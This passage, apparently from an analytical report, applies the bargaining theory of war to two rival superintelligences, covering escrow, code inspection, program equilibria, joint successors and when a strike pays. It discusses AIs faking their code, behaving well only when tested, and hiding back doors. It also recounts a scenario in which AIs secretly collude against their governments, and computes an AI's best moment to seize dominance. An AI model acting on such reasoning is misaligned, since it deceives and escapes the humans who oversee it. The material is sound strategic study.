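The leader could also stop improving until the laggard catches up. If both double in capability every week and the leader is three weeks ahead, a three-week pause erases its eightfold advantage. The leader transfers nothing, so the laggard doesn't have to install software written by its rival.

To give the laggard much less reason to strike, the leader has to reduce the power it will eventually have relative to the laggard, not just take longer to reach it. Krainin found that a slow shift in power can still provoke a preventive war if it persists. If the leader takes ten weeks instead of two to reach a 95% chance of winning, the laggard still ends up with a 5% chance and has nearly as much reason to strike.

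Pausing makes the leader the declining side. In the running example, its chance of winning would fall from 0.60 to 0.50 as the laggard caught up. It could get 0.48 by fighting now and 0.40 by fighting after the pause, so it would agree to pause only if it expected to keep at least 40% of what peace saves. It would also need to know that the laggard would stop when the two were equal, because a laggard that kept going for another week would be twice as capable as the leader.

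Checking a pause is hard for both sides. A leader could leave its working software unchanged while it searched for improvements, then install them all on the day the pause ended. The laggard would see no change for three weeks, then a sudden jump. To be convincing, a pause would have to cover research as well as deployment, and the leader would have to show that it wasn't running a second project elsewhere.

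Liu and Wen, in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, model a different kind of restraint, in which a rising state keeps up costly trade barriers that shrink the market it and a declining state are competing for. The barriers keep the peace because the winner of a war would gain less, and because they become permanent if the states fight. They don't slow the shift in power. The rising state has to do enough damage to the market to deter the declining state, but not so much that the rising state would itself prefer war.

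A leader could imitate this by withholding discoveries that would make the contested resources much more productive, and arranging to destroy them if the laggard attacked. But a laggard on the same path would make those discoveries itself about three weeks later, so it would lose little if the leader destroyed them. The tactic works better if the leader has something that the laggard couldn't soon reproduce.

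The laggard may not wait for a voluntary slowdown. Liu and Wen cite work by Schram in which a declining state uses low-level conflict to slow its rival's growth and so avoids a full war. Limited sabotage of the leader's training might work the same way, as long as the leader didn't mistake it for the start of a larger attack.

### Proposals for the United States

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) contains the most detailed list of ways to promise restraint with powerful AI, but only for one government. It covers how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. Rivals who didn't believe this might attack before the United States gained that advantage.

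They begin with costly signals and find that the kinds most familiar from diplomacy are of little use. A state can make a sacrifice now, or commit to making one later regardless of how it acts. Neither proves good intentions, because an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack and would make the same sacrifice just as readily. By the same reasoning, a leader that destroyed some of its chips to show goodwill would prove nothing unless the loss left it too weak to break its promise.

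A loss that falls only on a state that breaks its word is more useful. Patell and Guest show in a simple model that this works if the loss is at least as large as what an aggressive state would gain from domination. In the running example, the leader could push the laggard's share down from 0.40 to 0.04 after two weeks, so the leader would have to lose at least 0.36 of the entire prize for breaking its promise, which is more than half of its own share.

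The table lists the main measures Patell and Guest consider.

| Measure | How they rate it | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises | Probably too weak alone | Voters and other governments that punish lying |
| Diplomacy | Useful alongside stronger measures | Diplomats and lasting relationships |
| Restrained officials, congressional control of first strikes and covert action | Adds some cost to breaking a promise | Appointments, laws and Congress |
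| Writing respect for sovereignty into AI systems' specifications | A signal, but not yet a guarantee | AI systems that follow their specifications |
| Assets held in escrow | Among the more promising signals, but speculative | A holder that the state can't rob |
| Weapons that can fire only after an attack | Speculative, but could rule out a first strike | Sensors that neither side can fool |
| Automatic loss of key assets after a first strike | Speculative, with a risk of false alarms | A reliable trigger, and no unconstrained replacements |

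The first three rows, which the United States could start on soonest, would be no use to two superintelligences, because they have no voters, officials or congress. The other four depend mainly on technology. A superintelligence might be able to develop it quickly, but its rival would then have to trust the result. Patell and Guest report that one proposed technology, chips with built-in limits on what AI systems can do with them, might take several years to develop. Even if a superintelligence designed such chips in a day, the chips already in its data centres wouldn't have these limits.

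Escrow is probably the easiest to adapt. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in another jurisdiction, use them remotely, and let the host seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A leader could put chips where the laggard could destroy them but not use them. To break the deal, the leader would have to defeat the laggard and rescue the chips at the same time.

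They see three difficulties with escrow, all of which get worse in a fast takeoff. An aggressive state might wait to attack until it got its assets back, or it might be able to steal them. A deposit that looks huge today might also be trivial to a state made far richer by powerful AI. If the leader could replace the deposited chips in a month, the chips would be worth much less to it than 0.36 of everything within reach.

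Patell and Guest also point out that a guarantee about one AI system is worth little if that system can help build another without the guarantee, so each generation would have to refuse to build an unconstrained successor. They think this would be extremely hard and could lock in bad principles. Rivals would also need proof that no hidden systems existed, which is harder to provide than proof about a system they can examine. Inspecting a rival's code, or replacing both systems with a jointly built successor, would be more direct ways to try to solve these problems.

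They are more hopeful about cases where rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the United States would abuse it. Partial reassurance might then be enough. In the running example, the laggard gets 0.40 if the leader keeps its promise and 0.04 if the leader breaks it. A strike is worth 0.32, so waiting is better once the laggard is at least 78% sure that the leader will keep its word. If the leader promises an equal split, 61% is enough. A leader that can't make itself more trustworthy can therefore offer a larger share instead.

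A lead of only a few weeks can also help because, as Patell and Guest point out, restraint may have to last only until the rival catches up. If the leader has reached a ceiling and the rival is still growing, an escrow arrangement that held for three or four weeks might be enough, and the leader would have less time to replace its deposit.

### Reputation and outside enforcers

People often keep promises because they will need others to trust them again. Two systems that are a few weeks old have almost no record of keeping promises. Even a perfect record would give the laggard little reason to trust the leader, because a leader that planned to betray it would keep every small promise until it could gain from betrayal.

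Reputation also stops mattering to a leader that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Patell and Guest argue that a state with a decisive advantage might outgrow the international system and care little about what other states think. They doubt that it would stop caring entirely, since ruling as a tyrant may be less attractive than prospering as a trusted partner. A superintelligence might not share that preference.

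Credit depends on reputation too. In *War with Sovereign Debt*, Krainin, Ramsay and Wang show that a rising state can sometimes prevent a war by borrowing against its future gains and paying its rival immediately. In one of their examples, the state can draw on about nine times the current year's benefits. They assume that the borrower repays whenever it can, partly because a defaulter would lose access to further loans. A leader that expected to control everything in two weeks wouldn't need further loans, so nobody should lend to it. Lenders in their model are also most reluctant when a shift in power is unlikely but extreme, because the borrower will probably be unable to repay.

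A strong enough outside enforcer could replace trust. Suppose a third AI promises to join whichever side is cheated, and that the strengths of two systems add up when they fight together. After two weeks the leader is 19 times as strong as the laggard. To hold the leader's chance of winning against the two of them at 0.60, the third system would need to be about 61% as strong as the leader.

A third system strong enough to enforce a deal would itself be a contender for dominance, and the leader might offer it a share of power to stay out of the fight. It would also have to keep growing as fast as the leader, or it could no longer protect the weaker system. Human governments could enforce a deal only while they could still shut down either rival, which is probably before either becomes superintelligent.

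## Making a promise believable by inspection or a joint successor

If a leader can find no outside enforcer, it could let the laggard read its software. The laggard could then copy and study the code and numerical settings that the leader's behaviour depends on. Governments can't offer anything comparable, because their future behaviour depends on people whose minds nobody can inspect. An AI system might also rewrite its own goals to include keeping a bargain.

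Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, see these ways of making a promise believable as a reason for optimism about AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AI systems that can do most things people can). An AGI could give its rival copies of itself to examine until the rival understood its commitments. Two AGIs could also build a third to carry out their treaty. If the leader used only inspection to reassure the laggard, it would keep its chips and its lead, which it could not do if it transferred power or slowed down.

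### Programs that read each other

Suppose two equally strong superintelligences must each decide, once and at the same moment, whether to strike. If only one strikes, it wins with probability 0.8. If both strike, each wins with probability 0.5. War destroys 20% of the prize. The table shows what each choice is worth to the system making it.

| | Rival holds back | Rival strikes |
|---|---:|---:|
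| Hold back | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Strike | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Each side does better by striking, whatever its rival does, so both strike and each expects 0.40, though each would have expected 0.50 if both had held back. This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz modified the game so that each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) restates his simplest solution, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both superintelligences submit this program, neither strikes and each gets 0.50. If one submits anything else, the other's program strikes, and the one that switched gets at most 0.40. Neither gains by switching, so the two programs form a program equilibrium.

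This solution is fragile because one extra space in the code would start a war. Two rivals that developed separately would never have identical software, so each would need to check what the other's program does, however it is written.

In one such test, a program holds back only if it can prove that its rival will hold back too. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls this program DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). Two copies of DupocBot will both hold back if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each is waiting for a proof about the other. If a proof that they both hold back existed, both would find it and hold back, so the statement would be true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that when a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can also prove the statement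 itself. So a proof that both copies hold back does exist.

A more trusting rule, which cooperates unless it can prove that its rival will defect, does worse. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that a program following this rule cooperates with DupocBot while DupocBot defects. A laggard should therefore ask for proof that the leader will keep the peace, since failing to find a plan of attack isn't enough.

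The other approach is simulation. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its rival's program and copies what it does. If that probability is 1%, the chain of nested simulations ends after about 100 levels on average. The drawback is that 1% of the time the program will cooperate with a rival that always strikes, leaving itself defenceless. In the game above, such a rival would get 0.402 on average, still well below 0.50.

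These games are easier than the leader's problem in one respect, because a player who defects is punished immediately. If the leader breaks its word in two weeks, the laggard will have only a 5% chance of winning a war. The laggard therefore has to threaten now to strike unless the leader's code shows that it will still honour a 60–40 split when the leader's chance of winning has reached 95%. The commitment must also bind every later version of the leader. If the code passes inspection, both sides get more than they could expect from a war today.

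### Revealing secrets only to a rival that has committed itself

Inspection can also help an attacker. Di Giovanni and Clifton give an example with two countries dividing a territory. The first makes an offer without knowing whether the second has a strong army. The second also has a weak point in one of two places. The first won't risk a sneak attack while it has to guess the place, but inspectors sent to assess the army would also discover the weak point. If the second country is strong, it may therefore refuse inspection, receive an offer meant for a weak country, and fight.

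Di Giovanni and Clifton propose a conditional commitment that covers information as well as actions. Each side submits a device, which is a rule that determines what that side reveals and does based on the other side's device. If the devices match, both sides reveal everything and carry out the agreed deal. If one side submits a different device, the other reveals nothing to it and punishes it. A country can then show inspectors its army because the matching devices also rule out an attack on its weak point.

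Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each side at least as much as it could get while the others punished it and kept their secrets. In principle, private information need not cause a war. But the theorem assumes that a side can withhold information but not fake it, that each device controls its owner's behaviour, and that both sides trust a shared source of random numbers. They say that neither human institutions nor current AI systems meet this standard. The theorem also doesn't show that the rivals will choose the peaceful outcome, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

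A system that reveals the code containing its commitment might also reveal its secrets. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest that each system put a copy of itself into a secure box. The copies read each other completely but can't act outside the box, and they report only what the commitments require. If a copy tries to send out anything its rival has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. Two superintelligences would still have to trust the box, but it could be far simpler than either and so easier to check.

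Without a box, the weaker side risks revealing flaws that the leader could exploit. *GENSTRAT* (2026) measured the value of reading an opponent's program. Language models played games for chips against fixed programs, sometimes with access to the program and a plain description of it. Access was worth an extra 0.72 chips a game (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.30). Unlike those programs, a laggard could change its software after an inspection, but a leader that found a serious flaw might strike before it did.

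### Language models that read each other's strategies

Most of this theory concerns tiny programs written by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could understand and write strategic code. They first gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when they hid the names of the strategies, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

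Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each match lasted ten rounds of writing, and before each new round the models could study their opponent's previous program. They told some copies to maximise their score honestly, some to deceive when it helped, and some simply to maximise their score. The deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulated population where successful types became more common, both honest and deceptive players could persist in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the plain score-maximisers took over.

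The programs relied on reading their opponent's code mostly in the first round, and the models later responded more to the opponent's past behavior. Two superintelligences deciding whether to fight would have no earlier rounds to learn from. The accuracy figures are out of date because current models read code far better than those of 2025. However, the lack of a track record is still a problem.

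*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) used strategies written in plain language. The dictator reads the recipient's strategy, then either splits a sum equally with the recipient or keeps it all. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 judged how each of nine strategies would treat the others and itself. Eight shared with a strategy that shares only with those who would share with it. Five shared with a strategy that always shares, and only one shared with a strategy that always takes everything.

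The game only partly matches a leader deciding how to treat a laggard. The dictator has all the power, as the leader would, but every strategy in the tournament also has to play the recipient, so a greedy strategy does worse for being greedy. A leader that had won completely would never be the recipient, so it could take everything without consequences.

A trusted third party also helped in experiments where models couldn't see each other's code. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games in which each player gains by defecting. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.07 without help, 0.80 with binding contracts for payments between players, and 0.70 when players could hand their decision to a mediator whose whole plan they knew in advance. The models proposed the contracts and mediators themselves, but the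 experiment enforced them, whereas rival superintelligences would have to supply the enforcement too.

### One successor in place of two rivals

The mediator in those games resembles a joint successor, a new AI that both rivals build to carry out their agreement. Some writers call this a value handshake. The rivals first agree on shares and design a system whose goal is to deliver them. Both check the design, then give the new system control of their chips, factories and weapons, which leaves neither with the means to break the deal.

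In the running example, the two superintelligences could build the successor today with a 60–40 division written into its goals. The leader would never reach a 95% chance of winning, because it would no longer be growing separately. Even if building and checking the successor used up 5% of the prize, the leader would get 0.57 and the laggard 0.38, well above the 0.48 and 0.32 they could expect from war.

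*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* discusses a version in which the rivals merge their utility functions, which are formulas that score how good each outcome is for a system. This would suit highly transparent systems whose goals fit into a compact formula. Today's AI systems have no such formula, because whatever goals they have are spread across billions of numerical settings.

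Even with exact formulas, a careless merger could ruin the deal. Suppose each side simply wants as large a share of the prize as possible, and the successor maximises

0.6 × leader's share + 0.4 × laggard's share

It will give the leader everything, because every unit counts for 0.6 in the leader's hands and only 0.4 in the laggard's. If the successor instead maximises

(leader's share)^0.6 × (laggard's share)^0.4

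it will divide the prize exactly 60–40. The laggard would need to understand how the successor uses the weights as well as what they are.

AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI, contains the best-known fictional example. In the ending where the race continues, an American and a Chinese AI design a successor called Consensus-1. Their governments believe it will enforce a treaty, but the AIs have built it to serve a private bargain in which the weaker Chinese system receives a small part of the resources of space. A joint successor protects whatever share the weaker side can negotiate.

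A comment on another scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, describes how a joint successor, Consensus-1, might enforce property rights. It would limit one AI to 25% of the resources of space and another to 50%, leave the rest for people to distribute, and use robotic police against anyone who took more. For this to work, the successor must be stronger than either of its creators, including any part of them that stayed hidden.

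A joint successor could cope with a small amount of cheating. Suppose the two rivals have equal numbers of chips and the leader secretly keeps a tenth of its own to run a hidden system. If the successor starts with the leader's best software and improves as fast as the hidden system, its only advantage is having 19 times as many chips. If each side's chance of winning a war is proportional to its strength, the hidden system has a 5% chance. If the leader secretly kept half its chips, that chance would be 25%.

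The handover is dangerous because whichever side gives up its weapons first is exposed until the other does the same. Small matching transfers would limit the risk but take longer. The leader might also put a back door in the successor's design that the laggard couldn't find, as it could when giving away its software.

### Whether the copy is the real system

Inspection can fail if the program shown to the laggard would keep the promise but isn't the one making the leader's decisions. Suppose two robots show each other their code before playing the prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons. The exchange proves nothing unless each robot can check that the code it was shown controls which button the other presses.

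A reader asked Clifton and colleagues how an AGI could tell a true copy from a fake. One of them replied that the question was important and that ignoring such practical problems could make the case for optimism sound too strong. He knew of no paper on games between programs that can read each other's code that really explained how one system could be sure it had the other's actual code. The group had assumed that AGIs might find solutions people can't foresee, but he accepted that they might equally find new ways to deceive each other.

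Duclaux and colleagues proved that visible code adds nothing if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its rival but acts differently. The rival's response stays the same after the replacement, so a player can switch from holding back to striking and get 0.64 instead of 0.50. Both players can reason this way, so the only stable outcome in the strike game is again that both strike.

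Testing a copy's behaviour has the same weakness. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a program can behave well on every test and differently elsewhere if it can tell when it is being tested. A copy of the leader might work out from its surroundings that it was in the laggard's laboratory.

Partial information can be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight simple programs that received imperfect clues about which of the eight they faced. They measured transparency as the share of this uncertainty that the clues removed. Among programs that cooperated only when at least 80% of the possible opponents, weighted by likelihood, deserved it, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. The exact threshold means little for superintelligences, which are not choosing from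 a list of eight known programs, but the result shows that a small improvement in inspection can have a large effect.

The running example gives a rough idea of how reliable an inspection needs to be. The laggard will wait if it is at least 78% sure that the leader will keep a 60–40 promise. Suppose it starts out 50% sure, and that an honest leader always passes inspection. If inspection catches 80% of dishonest leaders, a pass raises the laggard's confidence to 83%, so it waits. With a catch rate of only 60%, its confidence rises to 71%, so it strikes.

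Inspection must catch at least about 71% of cheats for the laggard to accept a 60–40 split. If the leader offers an equal split, 36% is enough, because the laggard will accept that with 61% confidence that the leader will keep its promise. A laggard that starts out only 20% confident would have to catch 93% of cheats before accepting 60–40. Inspection therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but a more capable leader will be better at hiding its cheating, so the detection rate probably falls as the capability gap grows.

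The leader could let its rival inspect its computers directly, which would show what code those machines were running but would not rule out hidden systems elsewhere. An independent party could certify which software was running where, if the rivals could find one they both trusted.

### Why the ability to fight may come first

Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why AGIs might still fight, even though they could be much better than people at making commitments. One is that competition early in an AI takeoff may make it risky to invest in cooperation. A leader that uses a tenth of its computing power to make itself easy to inspect has less for research and defence, and exposes its weaknesses before it knows whether the laggard will do the same.

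Superintelligences may also be able to fight before they can make believable commitments. An attacker may need only one overlooked flaw to disable a data centre, while a reliable commitment requires knowing that no important flaw or exception remains. This is a serious problem for rivals a few weeks apart, because a system may be able to attack this week but unable to design a trustworthy successor until next month.

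The third obstacle is computation, and greater intelligence may not remove it. Each superintelligence is trying to predict a system roughly as complex as itself, and that system may be trying to predict it in return. Duclaux and colleagues found a precise version of this problem in their small programs. When a program searches for a proof and fails, proving that the search failed can take more work than the search itself. Suppose the leader holds back only because it has looked for signs of treachery and found none. Even if it will hold back, the laggard may be unable to prove this within the same computational limits. This should be less of a problem for simple rules written to be easy to check, because verifying that a superintelligence can't launch an attack doesn't require predicting everything it will think.

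Clifton and colleagues add that commitment and disclosure can't prevent conflict if one side wants it for its own sake, or if the two sides commit themselves to incompatible demands.

### Demands that cannot both be met

The side that commits first can get a better deal. If the leader visibly binds itself to reject anything below 0.67, the laggard can take 0.33 or fight a war worth 0.32 to it, so it should accept. The laggard could use the same tactic, so each side has a reason to commit first. If both commit before seeing the other's commitment, they may lock themselves into a war neither wanted.

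Two systems that both intend to be fair can still end up fighting. Suppose the leader commits to dividing a prize worth 1 by present strength and insists on 0.60, while the laggard commits to equal shares and insists on 0.50. Their demands add up to 1.10, so they fight, with expected payoffs of 0.48 for the leader and 0.32 for the laggard, which is worse for both than either proposed split.

Di Giovanni and Clifton note that there may be several efficient and arguably fair deals, and that systems will need to coordinate on one or be flexible about which they accept. The two sides could agree to meet halfway if their ideas of fairness differed, which here would mean a 55–45 split. But a system that expected its rival to do this would gain by adopting a more extreme idea of fairness.

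In 2021, Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer proposed a partial remedy called a safe Pareto improvement. The rivals keep their demands but agree to make a clash less destructive. For example, if their demands prove incompatible, they could hold a lottery with the same odds as a war. The lottery would be worth 0.60 to the leader and 0.40 to the laggard, so both would do better than in a war without agreeing on what is fair.

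A milder clash could encourage tougher demands. A leader might settle for 0.50 when the alternative is a war worth 0.48 to it, but it would refuse if the alternative were a lottery worth 0.60. To make the improvement safe, each side must bargain as if a clash still meant war, and switch to the lottery only after bargaining has failed. The rivals would have to inspect each other to confirm that they will do this, and the loser of the lottery would have to honour the result. A safe Pareto improvement can therefore reduce the damage from incompatible commitments only between systems that can already make some commitments believable.

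### Finishing before the chance to strike has gone

All these arrangements take time, and the laggard's bargaining position gets worse while it waits. Suppose again that the leader's chance of winning rises by 0.025 a day for two weeks, so that a strike's value to the laggard starts at 0.32 and falls by 0.02 a day.

The two superintelligences agree to build a joint successor that will divide the prize 60–40. Inspecting each other takes two days, designing and testing the successor takes three, and handing over control takes half a day. After those 5.5 days, the leader could get 0.59 of the prize by fighting, slightly less than the 0.60 it was promised, so it completes the handover.

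If the laggard finds something suspicious and needs two more days to settle its doubts, the handover slips to day 7.5. By then the leader could get 0.63 by fighting, so it would no longer want the original deal. The laggard's own strike would be worth only 0.17, so it would have to accept much worse terms.

The deadline depends on how much the leader receives. The table gives the last day the leader would still prefer the handover to war. The final column assumes that the work takes until then, that the laggard can still strike if the work fails, and that the laggard compares waiting with striking today.

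| Leader's share | Laggard's share | Last day for the handover | Chance of success the laggard needs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 6 | 60% |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 8.5 | 85% |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 10 | 100% |

A generous offer makes the laggard more willing to wait but gives the rivals less time to finish the work. If the work takes more than ten days, no division can satisfy both sides, even though the leader's growth lasts fourteen days.

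These deadlines are optimistic, because the leader can reopen negotiations before it prefers war. On day four a strike is worth only 0.24 to the laggard, so the leader could threaten to cancel the project unless the laggard accepted 0.25. To prevent this, the leader would have to bind itself at the start, perhaps with a simple commitment that the laggard could check within hours, and leave the rest of the agreement to the successor. A pause in the leader's growth would also postpone the deadlines, but the laggard would first have to verify the pause.

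Faster thinking speeds up only the part of the work done in software. Suppose both systems do everything in software five times as fast, including improving themselves. The deadline for a 60–40 deal falls from six days to 1.2, and the time needed to inspect code and design a successor falls in proportion. But suppose handing over the data centres still takes half a day, because machines have to move and people or robots have to check the buildings. The handover would then take about 40% of the available time instead of 8%.

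## When waiting beats striking

While the leader is pulling ahead, each day of delay improves its odds in a war and makes a strike less attractive to the laggard. Once the leader stops growing, the laggard gains on it every day, and the leader becomes the side with a reason to strike soon.

The table shows two systems 21 days apart. Their growth accelerates towards a date T. The leader hits a ceiling three days before T, and the laggard reaches the same ceiling 21 days after the leader. The ratio formula with m = 1 gives the chances of winning, and war again destroys 20% of the prize.

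| Moment | Capability ratio | Value of a strike to the leader | Value of a strike to the laggard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 210 days before T | 1.1 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 21 days before T | 2 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| The leader hits the ceiling | 8 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| One week later | 5.7 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Two weeks later | 3.3 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Three weeks later | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Most of the laggard's losses come late. Its strike loses 0.11 of its value over the first 189 days in the table and another 0.18 over the next 18. If the laggard is still intact when the leader reaches the ceiling, it should wait, because three weeks later it will be in a better position than it was at the start.

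A strike is worth the most to the leader, 0.71, on the day the leader reaches the ceiling. Once the laggard catches up, peace is worth at most 0.60 to the leader, even if the leader keeps everything saved by avoiding war. So a leader that can't get a binding deal does better to attack at its peak than to wait.

Slower growth weakens the temptation to strike. If both systems double in capability every month until they reach the ceiling, the value of the leader's strike peaks at only about 0.50 and falls to about 0.40 three weeks later. The leader then does better by waiting if it expects to keep about half of what peace saves.

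The leader might also have more time than the table suggests. Suppose both systems double every week, the leader stops at 64 when the laggard is at 8, and the difference formula holds with k = 0.1. Two weeks after stopping, the leader still has a 96% chance of winning, so it could spend those weeks negotiating and lose almost nothing. Its chance then falls to 50% during the third week.

### The leader's best moment

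A leader that expects to fight eventually would like to wait for its peak, but the laggard may finish a defence before then. Suppose the leader's chance of winning rises by 0.025 a day, and a finished defence would cut that chance to 0.30. Let h be the probability that the laggard finishes its defence on any given day. The leader should keep waiting as long as

daily rise in its chance > h × (its chance now − its chance against a finished defence)

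If h is 5%, the right side is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 when the leader's chance is 0.60, so the leader should wait. The right side grows as the leader gets stronger, because it then has more to lose. The right side reaches 0.025 when the leader's chance is 0.80, so the best time to strike is around the eighth day, well before its chance would have peaked at 0.95. If h is 10%, the leader should strike at once.

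Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's Lag-Attack-Defense model gives a deadline for starting to prepare an attack. In the earlier example, the leader has 28 days to complete an attack that takes 14, so it can wait up to 14 days before it starts preparing.

Using all 14 days would be reckless. If the lag is uncertain by about three days and the defence time by about one, a leader that wants to be 95% sure of finishing first has to start by about day nine. It has to start even earlier if it knows less about the laggard's progress.

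### A takeoff that might stall

So far we have assumed the laggard knows that the leader's chance of winning will rise from 0.60 to 0.95. But the leader's next improvements might not work. Suppose that, with probability q, the leader's takeoff stalls and its chance stays at 0.60.

Striking now is worth 0.32 to the laggard. If it waits and the takeoff stalls, the leader could get 0.48 by fighting, so the laggard could get as much as 0.52 in a peaceful deal. If the takeoff continues, the leader will insist on 0.76 and the laggard can get at most 0.24. Waiting is better when

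0.52q + 0.24(1 − q) > 0.32

which means that q has to be above about 29%.

This assumes that the laggard will keep everything that peace saves. If the leader sets all later terms, the laggard gets 0.32 after a stall and 0.04 otherwise. Waiting is then never better than striking now, however likely a stall is, because even a stall gives the laggard only the 0.32 it would get by striking.

The laggard might also learn about a stall in time to act on it. If the leader's chance rises by 0.025 a day, a strike is still worth 0.28 after two days. Suppose the laggard finds out then whether the takeoff has stalled. If it has, the leader's chance stays at 0.65 and the laggard makes a deal; otherwise, the laggard strikes. The last column of the table shows how likely a stall has to be to justify a two-day wait.

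| What the laggard keeps of the savings from peace | Chance of a stall needed with no news | Chance needed if news comes after two days |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 29% | 20% |
| Half | 64% | 40% |
| None | Waiting never pays | Waiting never pays |

Early news about how the leader's takeoff is going makes waiting less risky for the laggard, provided the laggard can believe it. A leader whose takeoff was going well would have a strong incentive to fake a stall.

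*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) added this kind of uncertainty to the bargaining theory of war. In earlier models, both states knew exactly when power would shift and by how much. In Bas and Coe's model, a new military technology spreads by chance, so states must act on their expectations. A state may attack to prevent a shift that would never have happened, or hold back and then suffer a large one.

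They also found that even an enormous shift in power won't cause war if it is unlikely enough to happen soon. A laggard that sees a 2% chance of a breakthrough by the leader this month has much less reason to strike than one that sees a 90% chance, even if the breakthrough would be equally disastrous.

If the leader stalls on a problem that will also stop the laggard, its advantage will disappear in about three weeks. News of the stall may therefore persuade the laggard to wait but give the leader a reason to strike, especially if the leader is already far ahead.

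### The advantage of going first

The analysis above assumes that a side's chance of winning is the same whoever attacks. Fearon's gunslinger example shows the danger when attacking first gives an advantage. His general condition also allows war to harm one side more than the other.

Let p_f be the leader's chance of winning if it attacks first and p_s its chance if the laggard does. War costs the leader c_L and the laggard c_G, measured as shares of the prize. If the leader's peaceful share is x, it has no reason to attack as long as x is above p_f − c_L. The laggard has no reason to attack as long as x is below p_s + c_G. A peace that enforces itself therefore needs a share in the range

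p_f − c_L < x < p_s + c_G

No such share exists if p_f − p_s > c_L + c_G, meaning the gain from going first is larger than both sides' costs combined.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.10. If the leader wins 65% of the time when it strikes first and 55% when it strikes second, neither side gains by striking as long as the leader's share of the prize is between 0.55 and 0.65. If those chances are 75% and 45%, no division prevents a strike, because the leader needs more than 0.65 to hold back and the laggard will hold back only if the leader gets less than 0.55.

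Fearon argues that an offensive advantage creates this commitment problem only if it gives whoever attacks better odds of winning. If attacking just takes fewer resources than defending, the bargaining range narrows but doesn't disappear. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely, sides that care mainly about survival may find war less attractive.

He also doubts that the gunslinger problem has caused many wars by itself. In July 1914, Europe's leaders had extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology until that summer. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other causes of war more dangerous by leaving fewer deals that both sides can trust. In 1914, for example, a few signals of resolve were enough to commit both sides to fighting.

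A long peace is less reassuring between superintelligences than between states. Between states, it is evidence that their weapons don't make a first strike irresistible. Two superintelligences that invent new weapons every few days have no such evidence, because any peace so far held under older weapons.

*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that an attacker can choose among all possible forms of attack, so one form with no good defence is enough to favour attack overall. A reader of the post replied that few weapons have been that one-sided. German submarines nearly cut off Allied shipping in the Atlantic, for example, but Germany still lost the war. This objection is a good one for long wars, but it is weaker for an attack that disables a rival's computers within an hour.

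### How prevention and pre-emption reinforce each other

A first-strike advantage and a coming shift in power can together cause a war that neither would cause alone. Suppose the leader wins with probability 0.70 if it strikes first and 0.60 if the laggard does, and a war leaves 0.8 of the prize intact. By striking first, the leader can expect a share of 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the laggard 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32. These add up to 0.88, which is less than the whole prize, so a deal can give each side more than it would expect from striking first.

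If going first gives no advantage but the leader's chance will rise by 0.20 in two weeks, the leader could then get 0.64. Added to the laggard's 0.32 today, that makes 0.96, so a deal is still possible. If going first also gives an advantage, the leader could get 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72 by striking first in two weeks. The total is then 1.04, and no deal can satisfy both sides. In this model, a deal becomes impossible when the first-strike gain and the coming shift together exceed d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 here.

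But fear of a preventive attack is often a poor reason for the leader to strike early, because a rising side can gain so much by waiting. In the running example, fighting will be worth 0.76 to the leader in two weeks. With the small first-strike advantage just described, attacking today is worth 0.56 and being attacked is worth 0.48. The leader should wait unless it thinks the chance of being attacked in the meantime is above about 71%.

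Waiting makes sense only if the leader can survive a first strike without too much damage. If the leader wins 80% of the time when it strikes first and only 30% when the laggard strikes first, it should strike once it thinks the chance of being attacked is above about 23%. Protecting its data centres might therefore do more for peace than promising not to attack, since a leader that can survive a first strike has less reason to fear one.

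A large first-strike advantage can block negotiations too. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its chief of staff estimated a fifty-fifty chance of winning if Japan attacked immediately, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. As Fearon points out, Japan couldn't correct Russia's mistake by explaining its war plans, because revealing the plans might have ruined them. A laggard that has found a hole in the leader's defences has the same problem, because proving its strength to seek a better deal would let the leader close the hole.

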